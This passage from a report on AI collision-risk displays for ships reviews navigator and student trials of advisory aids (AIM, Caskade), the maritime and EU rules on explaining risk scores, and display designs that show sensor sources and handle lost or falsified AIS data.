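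AIM suggests a change of course or speed when a target's CPA and TCPA fall within set limits. It assumes every other ship will keep its course and speed. A "play ahead" function lets the navigator run the suggested manoeuvre forward on the chart and see where each ship would end up.

The 19 participants were all Swedish men. Seven were in their final year of training, and the others included serving officers, pilots and teachers. They worked in groups of three, each man on his own simulated bridge, through three encounters of about 25 minutes in calm weather and good visibility. They had AIM in some runs and only the usual instruments in others. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each group for about an hour.

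The navigators mostly used AIM to check a plan they had already made. They described it as a "co-pilot", a "thought checker" and an "option generator". They most valued playing the manoeuvre ahead, because it showed them the likely consequences of a turn and when they could return to their route. A radar's trial manoeuvre shows some of this, but they considered AIM's version more advanced.

Whether navigators rejected AIM depended a good deal on when it first disagreed with them. If an early suggestion clashed with their plan, they tended to criticise it strongly and soon stopped treating AIM as useful. Some called it potentially dangerous. Navigators whose plans matched the early suggestions were more forgiving of a later mismatch. A poor suggestion in the first few minutes could therefore lead a navigator to disregard an aid's advice for the rest of the encounter, even when it was right.

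The navigators gave two kinds of reason for their doubts. The first was opacity, as several called AIM a "black box" and wanted to know how and why it had arrived at a suggestion, though they also worried about having too much on the screen. The second was that AIM assessed the traffic only from their own ship's position. It did not account for how two other ships might have to manoeuvre for each other, or how a turn by their own ship would affect them. The navigators regarded that wider view as part of good seamanship, and all agreed that AIM lacked it.

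An explanation would address the first of these complaints but not the second, and it might even lead navigators to reject the advice more often. A navigator who could see that AIM had assumed a ferry would hold its course, when the ferry was about to turn for its berth, would have good reason to ignore the advice.

The study also suggests that officers don't always dismiss advice that adds nothing. AIM agreed with the navigators most of the time, and they liked it for that. One said the confirmation "felt good". But they had used AIM for only a few hours, and confirmation may be less welcome after several months of watches. It also appeared on a screen they could consult when they chose, whereas an audible alarm interrupts.

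Aylward and colleagues did not report how often the navigators followed or rejected AIM's suggestions, or how often those decisions were right. The findings come from what the navigators said in front of two colleagues after a morning or afternoon in a simulator. They are good evidence of what navigators want from an advisory system, but weaker evidence of why they reject one.

### The Caskade experiments

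A series of American experiments did count how often people followed advice. Participants steered a ship on a screen while another ship approached from the right, and an aid called Caskade recommended a turn. The researchers had taught them two simplified rules: a ship must keep clear of another ship on its right, and it should do so by passing behind. This usually meant turning right.

Sometimes Caskade recommended turning to port, across the other ship's bow. Software that only maximised passing distance would do the same in the crossing example, where a 30° turn to port would give a CPA of about 2.1 miles, against 1.0 mile for the same turn to starboard. But the turn to port would take own ship ahead of the target, which Rule 15 discourages. An officer who saw only the recommendation could not tell whether the software had left Rule 15 out or had included it and given more weight to something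 else.

#### Advice against the rule

Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2020) ran the first two experiments, reported in *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance*. In one, the aid, Caskade, based its advice only on which turn would separate the ships most. In the other, its advice also took account of efficiency (how far the ship would depart from its course) and the rules. In both, people relied on the aid heavily but not completely. They were more willing to follow advice that agreed with the rules, even when this brought the ships closer together.

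Seventy-two psychology students took part in the next version online, on their own computers. *Effect of Procedural Elements on Trust and Compliance with an Imperfect Decision Aid* (Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues, 2021) first reported the results, and *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) gave a fuller account.

Each student worked through 40 encounters, of which 32 required a turn. For each possible direction, Caskade added up three equally weighted penalties, for passing distance, efficiency and breaking the rules, and recommended the direction with the lower total. The advice appeared after 16 seconds, and the student had 8 seconds to choose a turn of 15° or 30° to either side. The student then saw a score for the outcome, based on the same three measures. The researchers told the students which factors counted, but not the formula, and said that Caskade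 was reliable but not perfect. It recommended the wrong direction in 4 of the 32 encounters that required a turn.

When Caskade's advice was correct, the students followed it 72 percent of the time:

| Correct advice | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Students who followed it | 61% | 82% |
| Passing distance when followed (pixels) | 50.9 | 63.2 |
| Passing distance when rejected (pixels) | 42.7 | 24.3 |

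Even after learning that Caskade took the rule into account, students rejected about two in five correct recommendations to turn left. They also followed 68 percent of its wrong recommendations, nearly the same share as for its correct ones. They relied on the aid fairly heavily but were not very good at telling when it was right.

Pharmer and colleagues argue that the explanation nevertheless helped, because compliance with left-turn advice had been lower in their 2020 work. But their 2025 paper gives that earlier figure as 63 percent in the introduction and 48 percent in the results. It also gives two figures for overall compliance in 2020, 71 and 66 percent. The differences may arise because the 2020 paper contains two experiments, but they do not say so. Compliance with left-turn advice rose by 13 percentage points if the right comparison is 48 percent, but did not rise if it is 63 percent.

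#### Adding a confidence figure

The next experiment tested transparency more directly. *When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) reported it first, and the 2025 paper added an analysis of how students behaved on harder problems. Fifty-six psychology students did much the same task. All of them saw Caskade's recommendations, but only half also saw a percentage showing its confidence in each one. Caskade was less reliable this time, with 24 of its 32 recommended turns correct.

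The confidence figure made no detectable difference:

| | With confidence figure | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Followed recommended turns | 75% | 72% |
| Followed correct turns | 76% | 75% |
| Followed wrong turns | 61% | 51% |
| Passing distance, correct advice (pixels) | 50.0 | 47.8 |
| Trust in the aid, out of 10 | 7.2 | 8.1 |

All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. With about 28 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, though a statistical test gave some evidence that overall compliance rates did not differ.

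The confidence figure may have been part of the problem. It ranged only from 65 to 80 percent, while the advice's accuracy ranged from 100 percent on the easiest problems to 59 percent on the hardest. Students had little reason to treat a recommendation marked 68 percent very differently from one marked 76 percent, although the first was far more likely to be wrong. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this confidence figure than against confidence figures in general.

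Students' compliance with Caskade fell from 81 percent on easy problems to 73 percent on medium ones and 64 percent on hard ones. Pharmer and colleagues had expected students to rely on it more when problems were hard. They called a problem hard when the two ships would pass very close if nobody acted, because it is then difficult to see which turn is safer.

Some of this fall was justified, since Caskade made more mistakes on the harder problems and students rejected some of them. But students also followed correct advice less often on hard problems than on medium ones. Pharmer and colleagues suggest that the students trusted Caskade less after noticing its errors, or overrated their own judgement. If officers behave the same way, they will tend to reject an aid's advice in the encounters where they most need help.

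#### Trust and behaviour

At the end of each session, the students rated how much they trusted Caskade. In the experiment with 72 students, the correlation between trust and compliance was 0.45, so trust accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in how often students followed the aid. In the experiment with 56 students, the correlation was 0.59 with the confidence figure and 0.67 without it, so trust accounted for about 35 and 45 percent of the variation.

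Pharmer and colleagues also cite Patton and Wickens (2024), whose review of many studies found no significant correlation between how much individuals trusted an automated aid and how much they depended on it. Officers' questionnaire answers about whether they trust a new system are therefore a poor guide to whether they will use it.

### Does opacity cause dismissal?

The argument that opacity causes dismissal is strongest where advice conflicts with training. The turn to port in the crossing example shows a plausible way this could happen, and the navigators who tried AIM asked for reasons without much prompting. But the Caskade experiments, the most direct test of the idea at sea, support it less well than they first appear to.

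No experiment compared students who knew that Caskade considered the rule with otherwise similar students who did not. The evidence that explaining this helps comes from comparing one experiment with an earlier one that had different participants. According to the 2021 paper, the researchers added incentives as well as the rule, so students may have followed left-turn advice because doing so improved their score. One of the 2020 experiments had also already included the rule in the algorithm. In the later experiment with the confidence figure, both groups knew that Caskade considered the rule, so comparing them cannot show whether knowing this helped.

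In the experiment with 56 students, those who rejected a wrong recommendation from Caskade passed the other ship at about 21 pixels on average, much closer than the 56 to 58 pixels of those who followed one. Rejecting wrong advice should have led to better results, and the paper does not explain why it didn't. Part of the reason may be that "wrong" referred to the combined score, so a turn could be wrong because it was inefficient or broke the rule and still leave plenty of room. Without an explanation, it is hard to say which rejections in these experiments were errors and which were good judgement.

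The 2025 paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether safety improved after the researchers added the rule. Its discussion of the experiment with 72 students reports larger passing distances than in 2020, but its general discussion reports that the distances were equivalent and that the expected improvement did not appear.

The students who took part had learned the rule a few minutes earlier and had one other ship to avoid, with no radio, no view from a window and nothing at stake. A ship's officer has applied the rule for years and answers for the outcome. That could make an officer more reluctant than the students to turn left, but also better at recognising when departing from the rule is justified. An officer who refuses an unexplained aid's advice to cross another ship's bow may be navigating properly, even if an experiment would count the refusal as dismissal.

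Evidence from related tasks is mixed. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, by Patton, Wickens and Smith, tested an aid that highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile. Half of the participants were also told why the aid had picked that ship. People often followed the aid, and it made them faster and more accurate, but the explanation had little effect on any part of their performance. Pharmer and colleagues cite a review by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) that pooled experiments from several fields and found that transparency increased people's dependence on automation and improved their accuracy. Transparency can have these effects on average even if particular explanations, including the two tested with ships, have little effect.

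Most studies with professional navigators have not tested whether opacity causes them to dismiss bridge aids. In one experiment in the doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, 34 navigators supervised a collision-avoidance system. Transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance, but not their mental workload. In *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships*, navigators tried a system that suggested routes and then discussed how trustworthy and interpretable it was. Better awareness and favourable opinions are useful, but neither shows that officers would stop rejecting correct advice.

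Opacity explains much less of the dismissal of alarms, though it makes matters worse on some bridges. Fewer than a third of the bridge officers whom Schliemann-Haug interviewed could fully tell which system an alarm came from, and some avoided the "mute all" button because it also removed any trace of the source. Clearer labels would help these officers. But the officers who set their CPA limits to zero on the Elbe were switching off one of the easiest alarms on the bridge to understand, and the chief mate who saw no value in the alerts about crossing areas knew what they meant. They had all stopped paying attention to alarms that were of no use to them at the time.

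An owner whose officers ignore a risk display can find out why before paying for explanations. If the system's log shows that only 1 flag in 22 led to action, the owner should first address the limits that trigger flags and the false-flag rate. If officers act on most flags but reject the suggested manoeuvres, the owner should review those manoeuvres with an experienced navigator, who may find that the advice was bad or came without a reason.

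## What maritime rules and AI law require of the display

As of December 2026, none of the binding rules described here requires a display to explain why an AI system gave a ship a particular risk score. Some come close, requiring officers to judge the risk of collision on adequate information and makers of approved equipment to show what set off an alarm. IMO's new code for autonomous ships goes further and calls for explainable software, but it is voluntary and mainly concerns ships that steer themselves.

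The duties also fall on different people. The officer is responsible for the look-out and the decision, the shipowner for how the ship is equipped and run, and the maker mainly for meeting the standards that apply to approved equipment. An officer may therefore have to judge how reliable a score is even though nobody was required to give them the means to do so.

### The officer's duties under the COLREGs

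Under Rule 2, nothing in the COLREGs excuses a vessel, its owner, master or crew from the consequences of neglecting the rules or the ordinary precautions of seamanship. The rule makes no exception for an officer who followed an aid, and it does not mention the aid's maker. Governments apply the COLREGs through national law, which can name the responsible people more precisely. The *Merchant Shipping (Prevention of Collisions at Sea) Rules, 2026* (2026) from DG Shipping, India's shipping regulator, puts the duty on every "master, owner, agent, or person in charge" and counts electronic navigational aids among the means of keeping a look-out.

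Rule 5 of IMO's *COLREG* requires a look-out good enough for "a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision". The officer must use all available means that suit the conditions, and these probably include a working risk display. After a collision, an officer might have to justify having switched the display off or having looked at nothing else.

Rule 7 is the hardest to reconcile with an unexplained score. It forbids assumptions based on scanty information, and a bare number does not show how good the information behind it is. For example, a score may rest on a single AIS report that is three minutes old. A ship at 12 knots covers 0.6 miles in that time, more than the CPA in the crossing example.

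Rule 7 requires the officer to assume a risk of collision when in doubt, so an unexplained high score is more useful than an unexplained low one. The officer can act on a doubt raised by a high score without knowing how the score was produced, but a low score can settle a doubt only if the officer knows what it is based on. In the crossing example, the nearly steady compass bearing indicates a risk of collision, and a low score from unknown inputs is no reason to disregard that risk.

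A risk score of 0.35 does not correspond to anything an officer can measure independently. Few officers could describe how a radar smooths successive echoes into a track, so they already depend on calculations they cannot see. But the radar gives its result as a range, a bearing and a CPA, and the officer can check the bearing with a compass. The Government of Western Australia's *Prevention of Collisions at Sea Regulations 1983* (1983) reproduce Rule 7, which calls for "radar plotting or equivalent systematic observation" of detected objects.

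Rule 7 limits how an officer can use an unexplained score, but it does not ban such scores. An officer may treat one as a prompt to look again, but holding course based only on a low score would probably breach the rule.

Rule 8 requires the officer to check that an action is working after taking it. If an aid recommends turning 30° to starboard in the crossing example and shows the expected CPA of about 1 mile, the officer can compare that figure with the radar after the turn. With only the new heading, the officer has no prediction to check. Rule 8 also requires the officer to act in ample time, which limits how much text the officer can read first.

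### What the equipment rules cover

The main treaty on ship safety is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Regulation 15 of its chapter on navigation, chapter V, sets aims for the design of the bridge and its equipment. The bridge team should be able to appraise the situation fully and have continuous access to clear, unambiguous essential information. The equipment should indicate the operational status of automated functions, and designers should minimize unnecessary work and distractions.

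These aims guide shipowners, shipyards, makers and the authorities that approve their work, but they do not settle whether a score needs an explanation. A maker could argue that "operational status" means only whether a function is on, off or faulty. The aims can also conflict, since a written reason may help the officer appraise the situation but takes time to read.

It is also unclear whether regulation 15 covers an optional AI display. It governs decisions made in applying certain other regulations, chiefly regulation 19, which lists the equipment that ships must carry and does not include AI risk displays.

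IMO's performance standards mostly use the word "should", but Regulation 18 gives them force by requiring approved navigation equipment to meet standards no lower than IMO's. Under the radar standard, for example, the equipment should clearly indicate the cause of a collision alarm. Two other standards are relevant to AI scores.

#### Data source and integrity

An integrated navigation system combines data from radar, position receivers, charts and other equipment. Under IMO's performance standards for these systems, resolution MSC.252(83), the system should check the integrity of its data by comparing at least two independent sensors or sources, if available. It should show which sources it is comparing and warn the officer if the check fails or is impossible. It should also mark data with their source and the results of these checks, so that other functions can accept or reject them.

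The Royal Majesty's equipment met neither requirement, because the autopilot could not read the GPS receiver's warning mark and the position alarm compared two sources that were no longer independent.

Software that calculates a risk score from an integrated system's data can therefore determine where the data came from and whether they passed the checks. The weakness is that the maker can use this information in the calculation and still show the officer only the final number.

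#### The reason for an alert

IMO's standard for bridge alert management, resolution MSC.302(87), sorts alerts by urgency and by the information an officer needs to deal with them. For some alerts, including danger of collision, a short message on a central alarm panel is not enough, and the officer needs to see the situation on the display for that function.

IMO applied the same principle to autonomous ships in May 2026. An audible alert should lead the operator to a display that presents, on request, "at least the cause of the announcement and related information for decision support". This text, which uses dangerous-target alarms as its example, is in an annex to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026).

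This provision comes closest to requiring a reason for a flag. It works well for a conventional alarm, where the cause might be that the CPA is 0.52 miles and the limit is 1 mile. With a learned score, a maker could state the cause as "risk score above 0.7". That may satisfy the wording, but it gives the officer no information about the other ship. The alert standard dates from 2010, and IMO did not write it with learned scores in mind.

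Nor does meeting the standard guarantee a manageable number of alarms, as Schliemann-Haug's counts showed.

IMO usually writes performance standards for one type of equipment at a time. At its May 2026 session it adopted one for the new VHF data exchange system, but it has none for AI risk scores. If a score is built into an approved radar, the radar's other alarms must still meet a standard, but a separate screen showing the score may have no such requirement.

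### The IMO code for autonomous ships

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code) at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, DNV's *IMO MSC 111* reports. The code took effect on 1 July. It is not mandatory, so each government chooses whether to apply it.

IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version of the voluntary code in 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations considered this unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead, according to the main volume of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. Before then, governments and industry are to report their experience with the voluntary code. The committee did not have time to plan this phase and postponed the work to its December 2026 session.

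The committee also decided to wait until the later phase to consider Saudi Arabia's proposal for provisions on how people and automation interact, the subject closest to overreliance and dismissal.

#### What it says about oversight and explanation

Under the code, the crew and remote operators who manage a ship's autonomous functions should be able to "understand and interpret system outputs", verify the system's decisions where appropriate, and override the system. They should have ample time and enough information to build situation awareness before taking control. The software should let them check the accuracy of its output at any time. A human master remains responsible for the ship in every mode.

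Under the code, software should also be "transparent and explainable" throughout its life and "for all decision-making processes". The next sentence sets a narrower aim, that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how its makers developed it and how it operates, supported by auditable methods, data sources and documents. A maker could provide much of this through a manual and a training course and show nothing extra on the screen during an encounter, although the first sentence alone sounds like a demand for a reason with every score.

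According to the chapter on alerts, an alert should give its cause on request and contain enough information for the operator to understand the consequences of the situation and decide what to do. If practicable, there should be only one alert for each situation.

Under another provision, the ship should log enough detail to reconstruct what happened, including automated decisions, and keep the data for at least 30 days. These records could help an investigator explain a score after a collision, but they do not help the officer during the encounter.

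#### Whether it covers a crewed ship with decision support

The code applies only to cargo ships with systems that enable autonomous or remote operation, and only when the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) considers other rules impracticable or insufficient. Ships with a crew on board are not exempt. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which analyses an advanced draft, gives the same interpretation.

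According to the preamble, more automation does not in itself make a ship autonomous. The test is whether autonomous or remotely operated technology is "augmenting or replacing" work the crew would otherwise do. An AI score could be said to augment the officer's work, so whether it meets the test depends on what "autonomous" means.

The code defines a process as autonomous if its designers intend it to determine "control actions" without human intervention under specified conditions. Control actions include gathering and analysing information as well as deciding and acting. Read literally, the definition covers software that scores the traffic by itself, but it also covers the tracking function of an ordinary radar, which IMO is very unlikely to have intended.

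On the more plausible reading, the code does not apply to a display that only advises the officer, but may apply when a system alters course itself. The code could then cover HiNAS Control while it carries out an avoiding manoeuvre, but not while it assesses the traffic. The flag state makes the final decision, so an owner buying a product with both modes has good reason to ask it before installation.

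### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires makers to design these systems so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the systems, and mentions the danger of automation bias. Both articles would be useful on a ship's bridge, but neither applies directly to approved marine equipment.

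The EU AI Act applies only in part to high-risk AI in some products that already have their own approval rules. These products include equipment covered by the Marine Equipment Directive (2014/90/EU), such as radar and ECDIS, which international conventions require the flag state to approve on EU-flagged ships. The Act lists this directive in Section B of Annex I. Only Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112 apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

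These articles do not require the maker to explain a score. Article 6(1) determines which systems are high-risk, and Article 60a concerns testing in real-world conditions. Article 105 amends the Marine Equipment Directive so that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, into account when it adopts technical specifications and testing standards for marine equipment. A future marine standard could therefore impose transparency duties on makers. Until then, Articles 13 and 14 do not bind the maker of an approved radar or the shipowner who buys it.

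The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, left this arrangement in place. It also clarified what counts as a safety component, which helps decide whether an AI system is high-risk. A component now fulfils a safety function if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. A collision-risk score seems to fit that description. Software meant only to save fuel would not, although a component can still qualify if its failure would endanger people or property.

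The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, and high-risk duties for AI built into Annex I products start on 2 August 2028, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. Buyers of marine equipment should not expect to start receiving Article 13 explanations in 2028, because the exception for Section B products will still apply.

A separate AI display that needs no flag-state approval probably falls outside the Marine Equipment Directive, so it would not become high-risk by this route. The Act's general transparency duties might still apply, but they cover matters such as telling people they are dealing with an AI system and labelling deepfakes. An officer could learn from such a notice that AI produced the score, but not why the ferry scored 0.7.

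### What classification societies ask for

Classification societies set rules for the ships they certify, and flag states often authorise them to approve equipment and issue certificates. An owner who wants a society's certificate must follow its rules, but its recommendations are binding only when a contract or approval refers to them.

DNV's recommended practice for assuring AI-enabled systems, DNV-RP-0671, is built around claims about the system and the evidence for them. A maker that claims a camera detects unlit boats at a certain range, for example, would have to show test results from dark nights as well as clear days. The maker could treat explanation the same way, by claiming that officers can tell which sensor a score depends on and testing whether they can. This is stricter than a general promise of transparency, but its value depends on which claims the maker and the classification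 society choose to examine.

The societies also have common requirements, UR E22, for how makers develop, test and change the software in computer-based systems. The MASS Code cites UR E22 as a reference for software quality. Controlling software changes matters for a risk score because an update could alter the score for the same traffic, but such control does not explain the score to the officer.

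A type-approval certificate therefore leaves some of a buyer's questions unanswered. DNV's approval of HiNAS Control, for example, does not by itself show whether an officer can find out why the system flagged a vessel. The buyer can ask the maker what the approval criteria were and whether they included trials with officers.

### Who has to explain what

Owners can close most of the gaps below through the purchase contract. For example, they could copy into it the MASS Code's wording on alerts and add that "score above limit" does not count as a cause.

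| Rule and status in December 2026 | Who has the duty | Explanation required | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLREG Rules 2, 5, 7 and 8 (binding) | Officer, master and shipowner | None from the display, but the officer needs adequate information to judge the risk | The maker has no duty to supply that information |
| SOLAS regulation V/15 (binding) | Those who design, equip and approve the bridge | Clear information and the status of automated functions | It sets general aims and may not cover an optional AI display |
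| IMO standard for integrated navigation systems (binding for approved equipment through SOLAS) | Maker | Sources used for integrity checks, and a warning if a check fails | A score calculated from the data can hide both |
| IMO standard for bridge alerts (binding for approved equipment through SOLAS) | Maker | Information the officer needs to assess the alert | A maker might offer the score itself as the cause |
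| MASS Code (voluntary) | Flag states, shipowners and makers that apply it | Explainable software, outputs the crew can interpret, and the cause of an alert on request | It probably does not cover a display that only advises |
| EU AI Act, for approved marine equipment (binding) | European Commission, when it sets marine standards | None directly from the maker | Articles 13 and 14 have no effect until a marine standard includes them |
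| Classification-society guidance (binding if a contract or approval refers to it) | Maker or shipowner | Depends on the claims or criteria chosen | A certificate may not cover reasons for individual scores |

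## Choosing the information and data to show

The rules leave the maker of a risk display to decide what goes on the screen. Koen van de Merwe, a researcher at DNV, started from the judgements a navigator has to make, rather than from what the software calculates, and worked out what information each judgement needs. A buyer can use the resulting list to check whether a display lets the officer find the information for every judgement.

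### From the officer's task to a list of information

For the doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators. Interviews alone can mislead because people don't always describe their own work accurately. For instance, the officers in the Strait of Gibraltar greatly underestimated how many alarms they had heard.

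Van de Merwe's (2023) slides for the talk *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* outline the rest of the method. He combined the observations with the COLREGs, procedures and case studies of traffic situations. He then worked down from the navigator's goals to the decisions, tasks and information that each goal requires. The analysis covered both a navigator who controls the ship and a supervisor who monitors an automated system. Experts checked the analysis in workshops.

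For the crossing example, part of such an analysis might look like this:

1. The goal is to pass the target safely and return to the planned route.
2. One decision is whether own ship has to give way.
3. To make that decision, the officer has to establish whether the ships are crossing, meeting head-on or overtaking, and whether anything restricts the target's ability to manoeuvre.
4. For that task, the officer needs the target's heading, the direction from which own ship is approaching it, and the target's type and status.

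The officer cannot get any of the information in step 4 from a risk score of 0.66.

Van de Merwe sorted the information using a four-stage model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. Designers normally use the model to decide which parts of a job to automate, but he used it to decide which information to disclose. The table applies the stages to the crossing example.

| Stage | The officer's question | Information needed |
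|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is this the ship I can see from the window? | Position, type of vessel, sensors that detected it |
| Analysis | Is there a risk of collision, and who gives way? | CPA, TCPA, change of bearing, type of encounter, restrictions on either ship |
| Planning | Is the suggested manoeuvre safe, and large enough to notice? | New course and speed, starting time, expected CPA for each nearby ship |
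| Control | Is the manoeuvre working? | Actual course and speed, current CPA |

### Decision first, then analysis, then data

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) point out in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* that a list like this does not determine how much to show at once. Showing everything would probably overload the supervisor, while a few isolated items might not be enough to understand the system's behaviour.

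Their solution was to work backwards through the stages. They reasoned that a supervisor first needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision, so its decision and planned action come first. The analysis behind the decision comes next, followed by the input data. They drew three layers over a radar picture of a head-on encounter, each adding to the one before:

- The decision layer shows own ship's planned track for the next three steps of six minutes each, and the letters "GW" for "give way". A table gives the current and next actions, including speed. The supervisor can see that the system is about to turn 12° to starboard.
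- The analysis layer marks the ship on a collision course in red, and another ship that matters during the manoeuvre in orange. Labels give the type of encounter and vessel. An indicator around own ship shows where it can go in the next six minutes, and tables list details of the targets and the factors behind the choice of safe speed.
- The data layer puts a green circle around every target, gives each one an initial classification and reports the status of the sensors.

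An officer can raise some objections from the decision layer alone. For example, they might well question whether a 12° turn is large enough to satisfy Rule 8.

Two licensed navigators reviewed the layers in five traffic situations, describing aloud how they thought the system would resolve each one. Their comments helped the researchers correct and improve the display, but two people cannot show how well it works in general. The researchers also simplified the situations by leaving out weather and technical failures and never putting own ship in direct conflict with more than one vessel. They therefore did not test the data layer with a failed sensor, which is when an officer would need it most.

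#### Adapting the order to a risk score

An aid that only scores the traffic has no planned action to show. The closest equivalent is the flagged ship with its CPA, TCPA and predicted track. An officer who has been keeping a look-out mainly wants to know whether the aid has detected something new or made a wrong assumption, and the predicted track helps with both. For example, if the track runs straight past a ferry's berth, the officer can see that the prediction does not include a turn towards the berth. If the aid also suggests a manoeuvre, the suggestion and its expected result belong in the same layer.

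One reason to show the data before the conclusion is that an officer who sees the conclusion first may interpret the evidence to fit it, as the chief officer of the Royal Majesty did with the radar echo. Forming a judgement before looking at the aid may give some protection. In the survey *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, respondents assessed each encounter before they saw the assistant's output, and most disagreed with the statement that they had changed what they intended to do. But their assessments were generally sound and the assistant was never wrong, so they had little reason to change their minds.

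### What "data considered" must include

Van de Merwe and colleagues' data layer shows whether the ship's sensors are working. For a risk score, the officer also needs to know which sensors contributed to the score for a particular target, because a working radar can still fail to track a small boat.

The same survey shows why an easily understood output is not enough. The assistant in the survey displayed how much speed and rudder had influenced its decision, and respondents generally found this output easy to understand. But some worried about faulty sensors, GPS jamming and GPS spoofing (the transmission of false satellite signals). An officer could not detect any of these problems from how much speed and rudder had influenced the decision.

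A specification could require the display to answer five questions:

| Question | What the display should show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which sensors detected this target? | Every sensor that contributed to the score, and any that did not | "Radar, AIS. Camera not used" |
| How old are the data? | Time since the last update from each sensor | "Radar 3 s, AIS 40 s" |
| Do the sensors agree? | Any significant difference in position, course or speed | "AIS speed 3 knots below radar" |
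| What is missing? | Expected data that have not arrived, and values the software has estimated | "Length estimated" |
| What does the system never consider? | A list that is the same for every target | "Radio agreements, local custom" |

#### Sensors and age

The display should show which sensors the target's risk score depends on. A list of connected sensors is not enough, because a system may display camera images without using them in the score.

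The label "not detected" can also mislead. If a camera has a clear view along the target's bearing and detects nothing, the officer has some reason to doubt the radar echo. If fog blocks the view, the lack of a detection is no evidence either way. Labels such as "camera: nothing found" and "camera: no view" would distinguish these cases.

Each sensor needs its own age. A single "last updated" time could refer to a radar measurement a few seconds old when the speed in the calculation came from an AIS report several minutes old. (How large the resulting errors can be is a matter for the next section.)

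#### Agreement between sensors

Two sources may agree only because they share an input, as happened on the Royal Majesty. On a traffic display, the data for every target share own ship's position, heading and speed as inputs.

AIS gives a target's latitude and longitude. To convert these to a range and bearing, the equipment needs own ship's position, usually from GPS. Radar measures the range directly. An error in own ship's GPS position therefore shifts all the AIS symbols away from their radar echoes by the same distance and in the same direction. If only one symbol is out of place, the fault is more likely to be in that target's data. Seeing the pattern helps an officer work out where to look for the fault.

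The display should therefore show the source and status of own ship's position, heading and speed once, for the whole screen.

#### What the system leaves out

An officer may have agreed by radio that a ferry will pass astern, or may know that ferries on this route usually wait for larger ships. The software may not have either fact. Some survey respondents thought an assistant could save officers time, which they could spend considering outside factors that the assistant might not have. To do that, officers need to know which factors the assistant is missing.

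A specific list of what the system leaves out is more useful than a general warning that it may not consider everything. A line such as "Does not predict how other ships will avoid each other" would have saved the navigators who tried AIM from having to work this out for themselves. Pharmer and colleagues reported that telling students which factors an aid weighed made them more willing to follow it, although their comparison was weak. A list of omissions is meant instead to help officers recognise when to overrule the aid.

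The list hardly changes from one encounter to the next, so repeating it beside each target would waste space. It belongs in training, in the manual and on a page the officer can open.

Makers may already have much of the other information. For example, an approved integrated navigation system marks the source and integrity of its data, and a buyer can ask the maker to include those marks with the score.

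### When AIS is lost or falsified

Suppose the target in the crossing example starts broadcasting false positions and a false speed of 9 knots while still moving at 12 knots. The false track begins at the target's true position and then falls behind it by 0.05 miles a minute. The risk score below uses only the distance and time part of the formula, with the first set of invented bounds from the opening section.

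| After six minutes | Radar | False AIS |
|---|---|---|
| Range (nautical miles) | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Bearing | 052° | 054° |
| CPA (nautical miles) | 0.52 | 1.36 |
| TCPA (minutes) | 15 | 17 |
| Risk score | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Suppose also that the aid flags any ship with a score above 0.7. The score calculated from radar passes 0.7 about a minute after the start, but the score calculated from the false AIS data never does, because a CPA of 1.36 miles limits it to 0.65 however little time remains. If the software averages the two scores, the result is 0.69 after six minutes, and the flag appears about five and a half minutes later than it would with radar alone. The officer sees one ordinary-looking number, with no sign that radar and AIS disagree.

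The officer should instead see both positions, 0.3 miles apart, with a line joining them to show that the software treats them as one ship. The label could read "AIS and radar disagree" and give the higher score with its source, "0.86 from radar". Showing the higher score is consistent with Rule 7. But it will produce more false flags if AIS and radar often disagree in ordinary traffic, so the maker should measure how often they do.

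The label should not say "spoofed", because the software usually cannot distinguish deliberate falsification from a faulty transmitter. The officer can tell which position is right by looking out of the window and taking a compass bearing. The bearings of the two positions differ by only 2° after six minutes, but by 6° after twelve.

#### If the transmissions stop

If the target's AIS data are correct but stop after six minutes, and radar is still tracking the ship, the CPA should hardly change. The officer no longer receives updates to the ship's identity and status, so the display should keep the last AIS report, show its age and indicate that the score now comes from radar.

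Losing a target's AIS signal is more serious if no other sensor is tracking the target, as could happen with a small boat in rough water. The software can then only project the boat's movement from its last report. If the boat speeds up from 12 to 14 knots just after its AIS stops, the real CPA drops to 0.19 miles while the display still shows 0.52. The officer should see a dashed symbol, the time of the last report and the words "cannot assess" in place of a current score. If the aid had already flagged the boat, the flag should stay.

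When data on a target is missing, the software should never treat the target as low risk or delete it from the screen. An officer could mistake the empty patch of screen for safe water, as happened on the Priscilla.

| Fault | What the officer should see | What the officer can check |
|---|---|---|
| AIS lost, radar still tracking | "Score from radar", with the last AIS report and its age | Radar track and view from the window |
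| AIS lost, no other sensor tracking | Dashed symbol, time of the last report, "cannot assess" | View from the window, radar settings, radio call |
| AIS and radar disagree about one target | Both positions, and the higher score with its source | Compass bearing |
| All AIS symbols displaced in the same way | One message for the whole screen, "check own ship's position" | Second position receiver, radar range to a charted landmark |

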